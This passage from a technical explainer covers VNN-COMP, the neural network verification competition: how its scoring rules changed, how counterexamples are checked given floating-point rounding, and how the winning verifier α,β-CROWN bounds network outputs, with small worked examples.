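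Among the more general verifiers, entering more benchmarks can also outweigh doing better on each one. In the 2025 regular track, NNV entered 15 benchmarks and scored 796.4 points, ahead of nnenum, which entered 11 and scored 740.3. nnenum solved more instances (1,596 to 1,101) and averaged more points per benchmark entered (67.3 to 53.1). NNV's lead depended on the CIFAR-100 result, though, and the two swapped places under the looser check. A verifier that shared the top score on eight of the 16 benchmarks and skipped the others would have scored 800 points and placed fifth.

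Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours verifiers that support every benchmark. They think this usefully encourages teams to write software that is easy to apply to new problems, but worry that the work involved may put off new teams. For someone with a particular kind of network, scores on benchmarks with similar networks are more informative than the total score.

### How the rules changed

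The yearly reports reuse much of their text. The 2025 report, for example, still notes that the penalty has increased since 2022 and that there is no time bonus "as opposed to previous years", although both changes date from 2023. The table gives each rule from the edition in which it first appeared.

| Edition | Right answer | Wrong answer | Bonus for speed | How the organisers settled disagreements |
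|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no points | no points | none | no ranking |
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for an easy counterexample | −100 | 2 for the fastest, 1 for the second | by comparing the verifiers' answers |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | 2 for the fastest, 1 for the second | by checking the counterexample |
| 2023–2025 | 10 | −150 | none | by checking the counterexample |
| 2026 | 10 | −150 | none | by checking the counterexample, with a special rule for near misses |

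In 2020 the teams used their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so a ranking would have made little sense. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the first scoring system. A counterexample was "easy", and worth only 1 point, if random tests or a simple attack could find one. The fastest verifier on each instance got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1. The organisers treated all times below one second as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so several verifiers could receive the full bonus.

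The speed bonus separated two tools that were otherwise tied on ACAS Xu. nnenum and α,β-CROWN each had 138 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and 28 of the counterexamples were easy, so each tool had 1,598 points before the bonus. The bonus added 312 points for nnenum and 134 for α,β-CROWN, which gave them scores of 100 and 90.7, as percentages of the higher total. In 2025, without a bonus, both solved all 186 instances and scored 100.

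Rewarding speed also made the ranking depend on how the organisers measured start-up time, which they subtracted from every run. A verifier called ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start when it used a graphics processor and 3.7 seconds when it did not. When the organisers subtracted a single start-up time from all of ERAN's runs, it scored 581.1 and a rival, OVAL, scored 582.0. When they used a separate time for each mode, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL scored 581.8. The organisers gave both third place.

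Disagreements between verifiers were also hard to settle in 2021, because verifiers did not have to submit their counterexamples. The organisers considered two ways to decide which verifier was wrong, a majority vote and "odd one out". Odd one out penalised a verifier only if it contradicted all the others, and ignored the instance if only two verifiers had answered and they disagreed. Both methods could penalise the only verifier that was right, for example one that had found a rare counterexample the others had missed. Bak and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed a standard format for counterexamples. Brix and colleagues later described the 2021 rule as a majority vote, but the benchmark scores in the 2021 report use odd one out.

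The 2022 edition introduced the format and required a verifier that reports a violation to prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, every verifier that answered "proved" is wrong. If it is missing or invalid, the verifier that reported the violation receives the penalty. α,β-CROWN lost 100 points for a correct answer because its competition version had not saved the counterexample, but it still won. The organisers also stopped distinguishing between easy and hard counterexamples, and have given 10 points for each ever since.

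*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 150 and dropped the bonus for speed. With the higher penalty, a guess is worthwhile only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right, up from 90.9%. Since then, an answer in the last second before the time limit has been worth as much as an instant one. Start-up time now affects only the time limits, so errors in measuring it matter less.

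A verifier still earns nothing for giving up early, so its best strategy is to keep trying until time runs out. Brix and colleagues noted in their review that, in practice, it is often more useful to recognise a hopeless case quickly and move on. They suggested a single time limit shared by all the cases in a benchmark, which would reward verifiers for doing so.

The points have stayed the same since 2023. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) introduced the regular and extended tracks in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues added a rule for counterexamples that miss the output condition by a tiny margin, which may be due to rounding. A verifier that finds such a counterexample earns 10 points, but no other verifier loses 150 points because of it. Two verifiers can therefore give opposite answers on the same instance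 and both get full points.

### The same answers under SV-COMP's rules

SV-COMP, a competition held since 2012 for programs that verify ordinary software, awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported bug. It deducts 32 points for a false proof and 16 for a false alarm. For both kinds of answer, a guess raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above 16/17, or 94.1%, which is almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP.

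The different weights can change which tool scores higher. On safeNLP in 2025, PyRAT had 331 proofs and 647 counterexamples, while nnenum had 340 proofs and 636 counterexamples. PyRAT scored slightly higher under VNN-COMP's weights, with 9,780 points to 9,760, but nnenum would have scored higher under SV-COMP's weights, with 1,316 points to 1,309.

The effect is larger for programs that only search for counterexamples. One of them, DNNF, found 41 on ACAS Xu in 2021. It scored 9.5 because many of them were easy and it earned few speed bonuses. Against that year's best verifier, the same answers would score 22.2 under VNN-COMP's current rules, or 12.7 with SV-COMP's points in the same formula.

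VNN-COMP awards the same points for a proof as for a counterexample, which gives teams a good reason to build strong attacks into their verifiers. On benchmarks with many false properties, attacks can add more to a score than proofs. α,β-CROWN had the best result on the CORA team's benchmark in 2025, with 131 counterexamples and 22 proofs. A program that found the same counterexamples and proved nothing would have scored 85.6, or 74.9 with SV-COMP's points.

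The case for SV-COMP's weights is that a proof covers every allowed input, whereas a counterexample is a single input that an attack may find quickly. False proofs are also more harmful than false alarms, since a user who trusts a false proof has no reason to keep looking for the fault. VNN-COMP penalizes both errors equally, but verifiers can avoid false alarms more easily because they can check a counterexample before submitting it.

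SV-COMP can also detect false proofs more easily, because its organisers know the expected answer to each problem. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof even if no competitor finds the bug. VNN-COMP has known answers for only a few benchmarks, such as SAT ReLU, and Kaulen and colleagues said they would explore using these answers in scoring.

SV-COMP adjusts for the size of its categories by dividing by the number of problems, whereas VNN-COMP divides by the best competitor's points. Under SV-COMP's method, a verifier's score does not depend on who else enters, so the reversal in the invented example could not happen. That method would have made little difference to VNN-COMP's regular track in 2025. On 13 of the 16 benchmarks, at least one verifier earned full points on every instance, so both methods give the same scores there.

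## How counterexamples are checked

When two verifiers disagree about a property, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, because a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof. On VGGNet16, a verifier has an average of 20 minutes to settle an instance, but checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network.

### The steps of the check

A verifier that answers "sat" also submits a file with a value for every input of the network and, in theory, for every output. Take the two-ReLU network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the false property "y ≤ 1.5". A verifier could submit x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 2. The check then comes down to four steps:

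1. Read the inputs from the file and ignore the outputs.
2. Check that the inputs are in the allowed set. Here, 1 and 0 both lie between −1 and 1.
3. Run the network on these inputs with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing ONNX files. The result is y = 2.
4. Check whether this output meets the output condition in the property file, which describes a violation. The condition is y > 1.5, so the counterexample is valid.

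Kaulen and colleagues report that some verifiers left out the outputs, or gave outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, and that the rules were ambiguous about such cases. The organisers therefore ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs, which loses no information because the inputs determine the outputs. If they relied on the submitted outputs, an error in how a verifier models the network could lead them to accept a false counterexample.

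### Why machines disagree

Rounding makes counterexamples harder to check. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) describes the two usual number formats. A 32-bit number has 23 bits for its digits, or about 7 decimal digits, and a 64-bit number has 52, or about 16. Neither format can store most real numbers exactly, not even 0.1 or 0.2, so computers round them.

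Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the property is that the sum never exceeds 0.6. With 64-bit numbers, a computer that adds from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, while one that adds 0.2 and 0.3 first gets 0.6. Only the first finds a violation, although both follow the same standard for arithmetic.

Different hardware often adds the same numbers in different orders. A neuron in an image classifier may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits such a sum into many parts that it adds in parallel, while an ordinary processor groups the products differently. The resulting rounding differences are small, since 32-bit numbers around 10 are about one millionth apart, but they can build up over many layers. They matter when a counterexample breaks the property by a tiny margin, which can easily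 happen because an attack may stop at the first input that breaks the property in its own calculation.

Rounding can also push an input out of the allowed set, because attacks often move inputs to its edge. If the upper limit for a pixel is 0.1, a verifier that uses 32-bit numbers stores it as roughly 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. An exact check would reject an input with this value. A verifier can avoid the problem by rounding its limits inwards, in this case to the next lower 32-bit number, about 0.0999999940.

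### The two rankings of 2025

A rounding problem came up while the organisers were preparing the written report on the 2025 competition, after they had presented the results in July. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the teams in November that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier editions, and they published two rankings because of it. In the strict ranking, a counterexample was valid only if it broke the property when the organisers ran it. In the tolerant ranking, it could miss by up to 10⁻⁶.

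The table compares the two rankings for the regular track, using figures from Kaulen and colleagues. The last column gives the number of answers counted as wrong only in the tolerant ranking, and the benchmark they came from.

| Verifier | Strict score | Tolerant score | Additional wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 12 (SoundnessBench) |
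| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2 (MetaRoom) |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 18 (SoundnessBench) |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 19 (CIFAR-100) |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 382 (safeNLP) |

The biggest change was on CIFAR-100, as described in the previous section. Under the tolerance, 19 of NNV's 190 proofs counted as wrong answers, which cut its score there from 100 to 0 and left α,β-CROWN with the top score. NNV had reported nearly twice as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and its almost constant running time suggests that it used that method here. The lost points put NNV behind nnenum in the overall ranking, which otherwise stayed the same.

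It seems that in the strict ranking, a counterexample that failed the strict check still earned points for the verifier that found it, but did not refute any verifier's proof. Kaulen and colleagues do not mention this, but each verifier has the same number of credited counterexamples in both rankings, and only the numbers of credited proofs differ. In the strict ranking for CIFAR-100, NNV has 190 credited proofs and α,β-CROWN has 29 credited counterexamples. These add up to 219 answers on 200 instances, so on at least 19 instances the two verifiers each earned 10 points for opposite answers.

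SobolBox's results on safeNLP suggest that the strict ranking let many false proofs through. SobolBox mainly searches for counterexamples, and its developer describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Other verifiers' counterexamples refuted 403 of its proofs with the tolerance, but only 21 without it. Most of the counterexamples that counted only with the tolerance were probably inputs that rounding had pushed just outside the allowed set, since it is unlikely that nearly all of them landed within a millionth of the output limit. Moving such an input back inside by a billionth would hardly affect the output, so many of these properties were probably false.

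The evidence against PyRAT is weaker. Two of its MetaRoom proofs counted as wrong in the tolerant ranking, which cut its MetaRoom score from 100 to 68.7. The benchmark tests whether image classifiers withstand camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the allowed range for a pixel can be very narrow. Widening it by a millionth on either side could therefore matter, and PyRAT's proofs may well have been correct for the original ranges.

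### The rule for 2026

Ladner and colleagues object to such a tolerance because it changes the problem. For example, the two-ReLU network's largest output is 2, so the property "y ≤ 2.000001" is true. But if each input may exceed its limit by a millionth, x1 = 1.000001 and x2 = 0 give y = 2.000002, which violates the property. A verifier that had correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points.

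In a larger network, the effect can be much greater. If a neuron adds up the 3,072 values of a small photograph, each with a weight of 1, adding one millionth to every value raises the sum by about 0.003.

Checking outputs exactly would be unfair, because an input can violate the property in exact arithmetic, or in the verifier's own calculation, but narrowly fail to do so in ONNX Runtime. The 2026 rule therefore lets outputs miss the condition by up to 10⁻⁴, though inputs must satisfy the property file exactly. A counterexample that needs this allowance cannot refute another verifier's proof.

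The next table applies the rule to the two-ReLU network.

| Property | Submitted input | Result of the check | Points for reporting "violated" | Points for reporting "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.5 | (1, 0), so y = 2 | Valid | 10 | −150 |
| y ≤ 2.00005 | (1, 0), so y = 2 | Misses by 0.00005 | 10 | 10 |
| y ≤ 2.0002 | (1, 0), so y = 2 | Misses by 0.0002 | −150 | 10 |
| y ≤ 2.00005 | (1.0001, 0), so y = 2.0002 | Input not allowed | −150 | 10 |

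The rule allows a margin of 0.0001 when checking a counterexample, so it can award 10 points for a wrong answer, such as a claimed counterexample to "y ≤ 2.00005" when that property is true. The organisers accept this to avoid penalising verifiers for small numerical differences. The margin is the same whatever the scale of a network's outputs. It is negligible if the outputs run into the hundreds, but it may not be if they differ by only a few thousandths.

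In 2026, opposite answers on the same instance both earned points at least once. The adaptive cruise control benchmark has 50 instances, but α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted each other on at least one. Such conflicts were far more common in 2025, but the verifiers with the most doubtful proofs that year also reported fewer proofs in 2026. NNV's proofs on CIFAR-100 fell from 190 to 93, and SobolBox's on safeNLP fell from 795 to zero.

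The exact check of inputs may have greatly lowered NeuralSAT's 2026 score on safeNLP. On that year's new instances, it gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for −3,270 points and a score of 0. It had made no errors on safeNLP in 2025, and both yearly reports list the same version of the program. The result tables do not distinguish false proofs from invalid counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues do not explain the errors, but counterexamples with inputs just outside the allowed set would be consistent with these results. If the 86 wrong answers had counted as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

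To make the check repeatable, the organisers specified ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, running on a CPU rather than a GPU. The CPU still varied between teams because it depended on which Amazon machine each had chosen.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it does not solve the underlying problem. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output may differ from the result in exact arithmetic, which many verification methods assume. A counterexample very close to the limit could still pass with one version and fail with another. Fixing the version makes the competition's results repeatable, but not necessarily mathematically correct.

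Kaulen and colleagues suggested research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware. In many cases, a verifier could already largely achieve this by continuing its attack after the first success until the violation is much larger than any rounding error. It could also run the final counterexample through ONNX Runtime before submitting it. Neither precaution helps if the property is false only by a tiny margin.

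### A bug in writing the file

The check is run on the submitted file, so a verifier can find a real violation and still lose 150 points if the counterexample in the file is invalid. This happened to Agate, an early version of a new verifier that David Shriver entered in 2026 without an institution. Agate ran an attack in parallel with a simple method for proving properties. Shriver reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples after the search made them invalid.

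Agate was credited with 254 proofs and no counterexamples, and it gave 955 wrong answers. On safeNLP, where the best verifiers found 662 violations, it had 162 proofs and 661 wrong answers, for 1,620 − 99,150 = −97,530 points. If it had given valid counterexamples instead of those wrong answers, its score on that benchmark would have been 76.2. Its points were below zero on all 17 benchmarks it entered, so it finished last with a total score of 0.

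The bug probably does not account for all 955 errors. On the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, Agate had 15 wrong answers, but α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at most seven could be false. On NN4Sys, Agate had one wrong answer, although α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. On the image-generation benchmark cGAN, Agate also had more wrong answers than there could be false properties. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right, at least 14 of the violations that Agate reported on these three benchmarks did not exist.

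On the other 14 benchmarks, the wrong answers could all have been real violations. With valid files for them, Agate would have scored about 436 points in total, close to twelfth-placed SobolBox's 450.8. Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended Agate's tests to catch similar ones.

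## How the winning method works

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that finished first in 2026, proves a property by computing a guaranteed bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops it, and the name refers to two kinds of adjustable number, α and β, that tighten the bounds.

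The two-ReLU network from the first section is small enough to follow the method by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and its output is y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It is true, since the largest possible y is 2.

### Looking for a counterexample first

One counterexample is enough to decide an instance, and searching for one takes much less computation than attempting a proof. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in small steps. Some proposers also use it to filter their benchmarks.

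The property y ≤ 1.5 is false, and a search starting at (0.2, 0.1) can show it. Both ReLUs are active there, so y = 2·x1. Three steps of 0.25 raise x1 to 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95, and y to 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9. The last point is a counterexample because its y exceeds 1.5.

The same attack fails if it starts from (−0.5, 0.1). Both ReLUs are inactive there, so small changes to the input leave y at 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. The same is true throughout a quarter of the allowed square, which is why attacks restart from many random points. The chance that ten random starts all land in that quarter is about one in a million.

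For y ≤ 2.5, no counterexample exists, so the attack fails from every starting point and the verifier has to attempt a proof. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who introduced β in *Beta-CROWN*, attacked each test image with 200 PGD steps and ran their verifier only on images where the attack found no counterexample.

### From intervals to lines

Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to bound an output, passes the range of every value forward through the network. Here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. It is loose because the method treats the ReLUs h1 and h2 as independent, although they share the same inputs and h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

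Linear bound propagation keeps that record. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that every bound remains a formula in the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 2)/2, which runs from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3.

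In general, suppose a ReLU's sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z. If u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*, and the two lines are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u·|l|/(u + |l|). In the example, the gap is 1, half of the ReLU's largest output.

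### The backward pass

CROWN, the method that gave the verifier the rest of its name, applies these lines to networks with many layers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, start at the output and work back to the inputs. To find an upper bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
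2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a line: the upper line if its weight is positive, the lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z with its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the largest value of the resulting linear formula over the allowed inputs.

The last step takes almost no time. If each input may move by up to ε from a central value, the formula's maximum is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For x1 + 2, with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1, the maximum is 2 + 1 = 3. A lower bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged.

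Step 2 needs the bounds l and u for every ReLU in the network. CROWN gets them by running the same backward pass for each neuron in the first layer, then for each neuron in the second, and so on. For a network with m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²·n³ operations, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight.

### α: adjusting the lower line

The values of l and u determine the upper line, but any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. However, minimising the area for each neuron does not always give the best bound for the network.

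Suppose the output were h1 − h2 instead. The ReLU h2 now has a negative weight, so its lower line enters the upper bound:

h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 − α·(x1 − x2) = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

The largest value of this formula is 1 + |0.5 − α| + |0.5 + α|. Since u = |l| = 2, the area rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of 3. With α = 0.75 the bound is 2.5, and with α = 0.5 it is 2, which is the true maximum.

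α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced, finds good slopes by gradient steps, the technique that also trains neural networks. It starts from some α for each unstable ReLU and repeatedly moves all of them in the direction that improves the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so it can stop after any number of steps. Wang and colleagues used 20.

The slopes also affect the bounds inside the network. Suppose the network has another layer with a single neuron, h3 = ReLU(h1 − h2), as its output. With the area rule, l and u for this neuron are −3 and 3, so its upper line is (h1 − h2 + 3)/2. Even if the verifier then finds the best slope and shows that h1 − h2 is at most 2, this line only gives h3 ≤ 2.5. If it adjusts the slopes before computing l and u, they are −2 and 2. The line is then (h1 − h2 + 2)/2, which gives the exact bound of 2. α,β-CROWN therefore optimises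 the hidden-layer bounds together with the final bound.

### Splitting into cases

Adjusting α can't prove that y ≤ 2.5. Both ReLUs have positive weights, so only their upper lines affect the upper bound on y, and bounding each ReLU separately with lines can't bring it below 3. The verifier has to split the problem into cases, using a technique called branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and handles the active and inactive cases separately, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each.

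| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 | proved |
| h1 active | x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 3 | split again |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

The proof needs three final cases instead of the four in the first section, because the verifier does not have to split the case where h1 is inactive. In a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, a case that the verifier proves after ten splits covers 2^290 combinations of active and inactive states.

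The bounds can also lead to counterexamples. The formula x1 + 2 is largest when x1 = 1, so the verifier can run the network on an input with x1 = 1, such as (1, 0). The output is y = 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5.

### β: using what a split reveals

A split also restricts the inputs. When h1 is inactive, x1 + x2 is at most 0, which rules out half of the square. CROWN's backward pass cannot use this restriction. Earlier verifiers used it by giving each case to a linear programming solver, a general program for optimising linear formulas under linear constraints, but such solvers are slow.

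Wang and colleagues add the constraint to the bound with a multiplier, β. Suppose that the backward pass for some other output gives the upper bound 2·x1 + x2 in the case where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Over the whole square, this formula reaches 3 at (1, 1), a point that does not belong to the case. For any β of at least 0, the term −β·(x1 + x2) is never negative in this case, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

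2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = (2 − β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2 ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

The bound is still 3 with β = 0, but it falls to 2 with β = 0.5 and to 1 with β = 1. No better bound exists, because the point (1, −1) belongs to the case and gives a value of 1.

Each split neuron gets its own β, which enters the backward pass at that neuron's layer. The verifier adjusts the αs and βs together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed hidden-layer bounds, the best α and β give the same result as the linear programming solver. If the verifier also optimises the hidden-layer bounds, it can do better than the solver.

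The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that no input can satisfy. Suppose one split requires x1 ≥ 0.5 and another requires x1 ≤ −0.5. Adding β·(x1 − 0.5) and β·(−x1 − 0.5) to an upper bound lowers it by β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound falls without limit, which shows that the case contains no inputs. Including β makes branch and bound complete in theory, because otherwise a verifier could split every ReLU and still miss such contradictions. Wang and colleagues note, however, that the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every unstable ReLU.

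### Choosing what to split

A proof can take seconds or hours depending on the order of the splits. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound, and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of the best candidates from BaBSR, computes the actual bounds after each split, and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues compared the two on a small CIFAR-10 network with 100 properties and a one-hour limit for each. With FSB, the average time fell from 226 to 118 seconds, the number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the number of timeouts from six to three.

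A verifier can also split the inputs. In the example, cutting the square at x1 = 0 narrows the range of both sums. For x1 ≤ 0, they lie between −2 and 1, and the new upper lines give y ≤ 1.33. For x1 ≥ 0, they lie between −1 and 2, and the lines give y ≤ 2.67. Cutting the second half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof. Cutting at x2 = 0 first would have been worse, because both halves would then have a bound of 2.67.

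Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small photograph produces 2^3072. For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN splits ReLUs instead.

### Clip-and-Verify

The team added another technique, Clip-and-Verify (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), for the 2025 competition. A bound that fails to prove a property for all inputs may still prove it for some of them. Clip-and-Verify removes those inputs before the verifier continues.

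In the example, the first linear bound was y ≤ x1 + 2. This proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this smaller box the bound is 2.4, as in the last step of input splitting above, so the proof is complete without any split.

The paper describes two versions. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box of inputs, as here, and then updates the hidden-layer bounds by evaluating their stored linear formulas on the smaller box. For one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recomputation could take 10 seconds. *Complete clipping* applies the constraint directly to the bound of each selected neuron, with a multiplier like β. In the example for β, the expression |2 − β| + |1 − β| changes slope only at 1 and 2, so its minimum must be at 0, 1 or 2. Complete clipping solves larger problems the same way,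 by sorting the points where the slope changes and picking the best. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver of similar accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three competition benchmarks with few inputs. The table gives the total number of cases and, for the clipping methods, the total time for the properties the verifier proved.

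| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC (drone control) | 142 million | 66 million, 98 s | 5 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest cases, but each case took longer. On LSNC it removed 96% of the cases and was slightly faster than relaxed clipping, but on NN4Sys it took more than twice as long. The verifier could also prove all but one of the properties that clipping proved on these benchmarks without using clipping.

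The benefits were clearer on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove the stability of a neural network that controls a simulated drone, over a large range of positions and speeds. Without clipping, the verifier ran out of time after three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger range, it succeeded only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

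### Cutting planes and exact solving

The upper line for one ReLU takes no account of the others. At the input (1, 0), the lines in the example allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, although both ReLUs really output 1. A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but some of these impossible combinations do not. One for this network is

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.

The cut holds in all four cases from the first section. Because x1 is at most 1, the cut proves y ≤ 2 without a split. Useful cuts are harder to find in a real network. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver, a program for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and includes them in the backward pass.

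BICCOS gets its cuts from the cases that branch and bound has already proved. If the verifier has proved the case where neuron 1 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, any counterexample that activates neuron 1 must also activate neuron 7. The verifier can use this fact as a cut in every other case. A cut that involves two neurons rules out a quarter of all combinations of active and inactive neurons, while one that involves ten rules out fewer than one in a thousand.

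For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, as Ladner and colleagues report. Each unstable ReLU, with input z and output h, gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The inequalities force h = z if a = 1 and h = 0 if a = 0, so the description is exact. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would give only the upper line from before. The solver works faster when l and u are close together, so α-CROWN computes l and u first.

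Wang and colleagues used such a solver differently, to tighten the hidden-layer bounds of four small networks that recognise handwritten digits. This step took up to 80% of the time limit, before branch and bound began. On the smallest network, they certified 69.9% of 1,000 test images, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA, the best rival method they tested. They found the approach impractical for much larger networks.

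### Functions other than ReLU

The backward pass works for any function that a verifier can enclose between two lines. Zhang and colleagues give rules for S-shaped functions such as tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Where the curve bends downwards, the upper line touches it at one point and the lower line joins the curve's endpoints. On networks with tanh instead of ReLU, the computation took only about 20% longer.

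GenBaB extends branch and bound to these functions. A ReLU is linear on either side of 0, so that is the natural place to split it, but for a curve the verifier has to choose a point. For example, a straight line joining the points on tanh at 0 and 2 is up to 0.28 below the curve. After a split at 1, with a line for each half, the largest gaps are 0.08 and 0.04. Further splits shrink the gaps but never close them, so Wang and colleagues caution that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such networks.

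### What each step gained

CROWN improved on its predecessor, Fast-Lin, mainly by allowing the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 random test images, measuring the largest ε at which each method could prove that the image's classification would not change to a randomly chosen wrong class. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN raised the average ε by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and increased the computing time from 9 to 17 seconds.

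The later steps are easier to compare because two papers tested them on the same networks. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, on 200 test images. The first network classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) with ε = 0.3, and the other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the next four come from Zhou and colleagues, who reran β-CROWN on newer hardware.

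| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, smaller network | CIFAR-10, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| With optimised α | 14.0 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| With α and branch and bound | 66.0 | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| With α, β and branch and bound | 70.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| The same, repeated in 2025 | 71.0 | 42.0 | 47.0 |
| With GCP-CROWN cuts | 71.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| With BICCOS cuts | 76.0 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
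| With BICCOS cuts and clipping | 76.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Images that withstood the PGD attack | 76.5 | 53.0 | 65.0 |

Branch and bound made the largest difference on the MNIST network and the larger CIFAR-10 network, but β added slightly more on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Optimising α without branch and bound helped a lot on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Adding β allowed another 4.5 to 8.5% of the images to be certified, and the BICCOS cuts added another 4 to 6%. One of the 200 images remains undecided on the MNIST network, and 27 remain undecided on the larger CIFAR-10 network.

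Clipping barely changed these results, but it helped more on the competition's image benchmarks. Together with BICCOS, it raised the number of instances proved from 121 to 131 out of 200 on CIFAR-100, and from 138 to 144 out of 200 on TinyImageNet.

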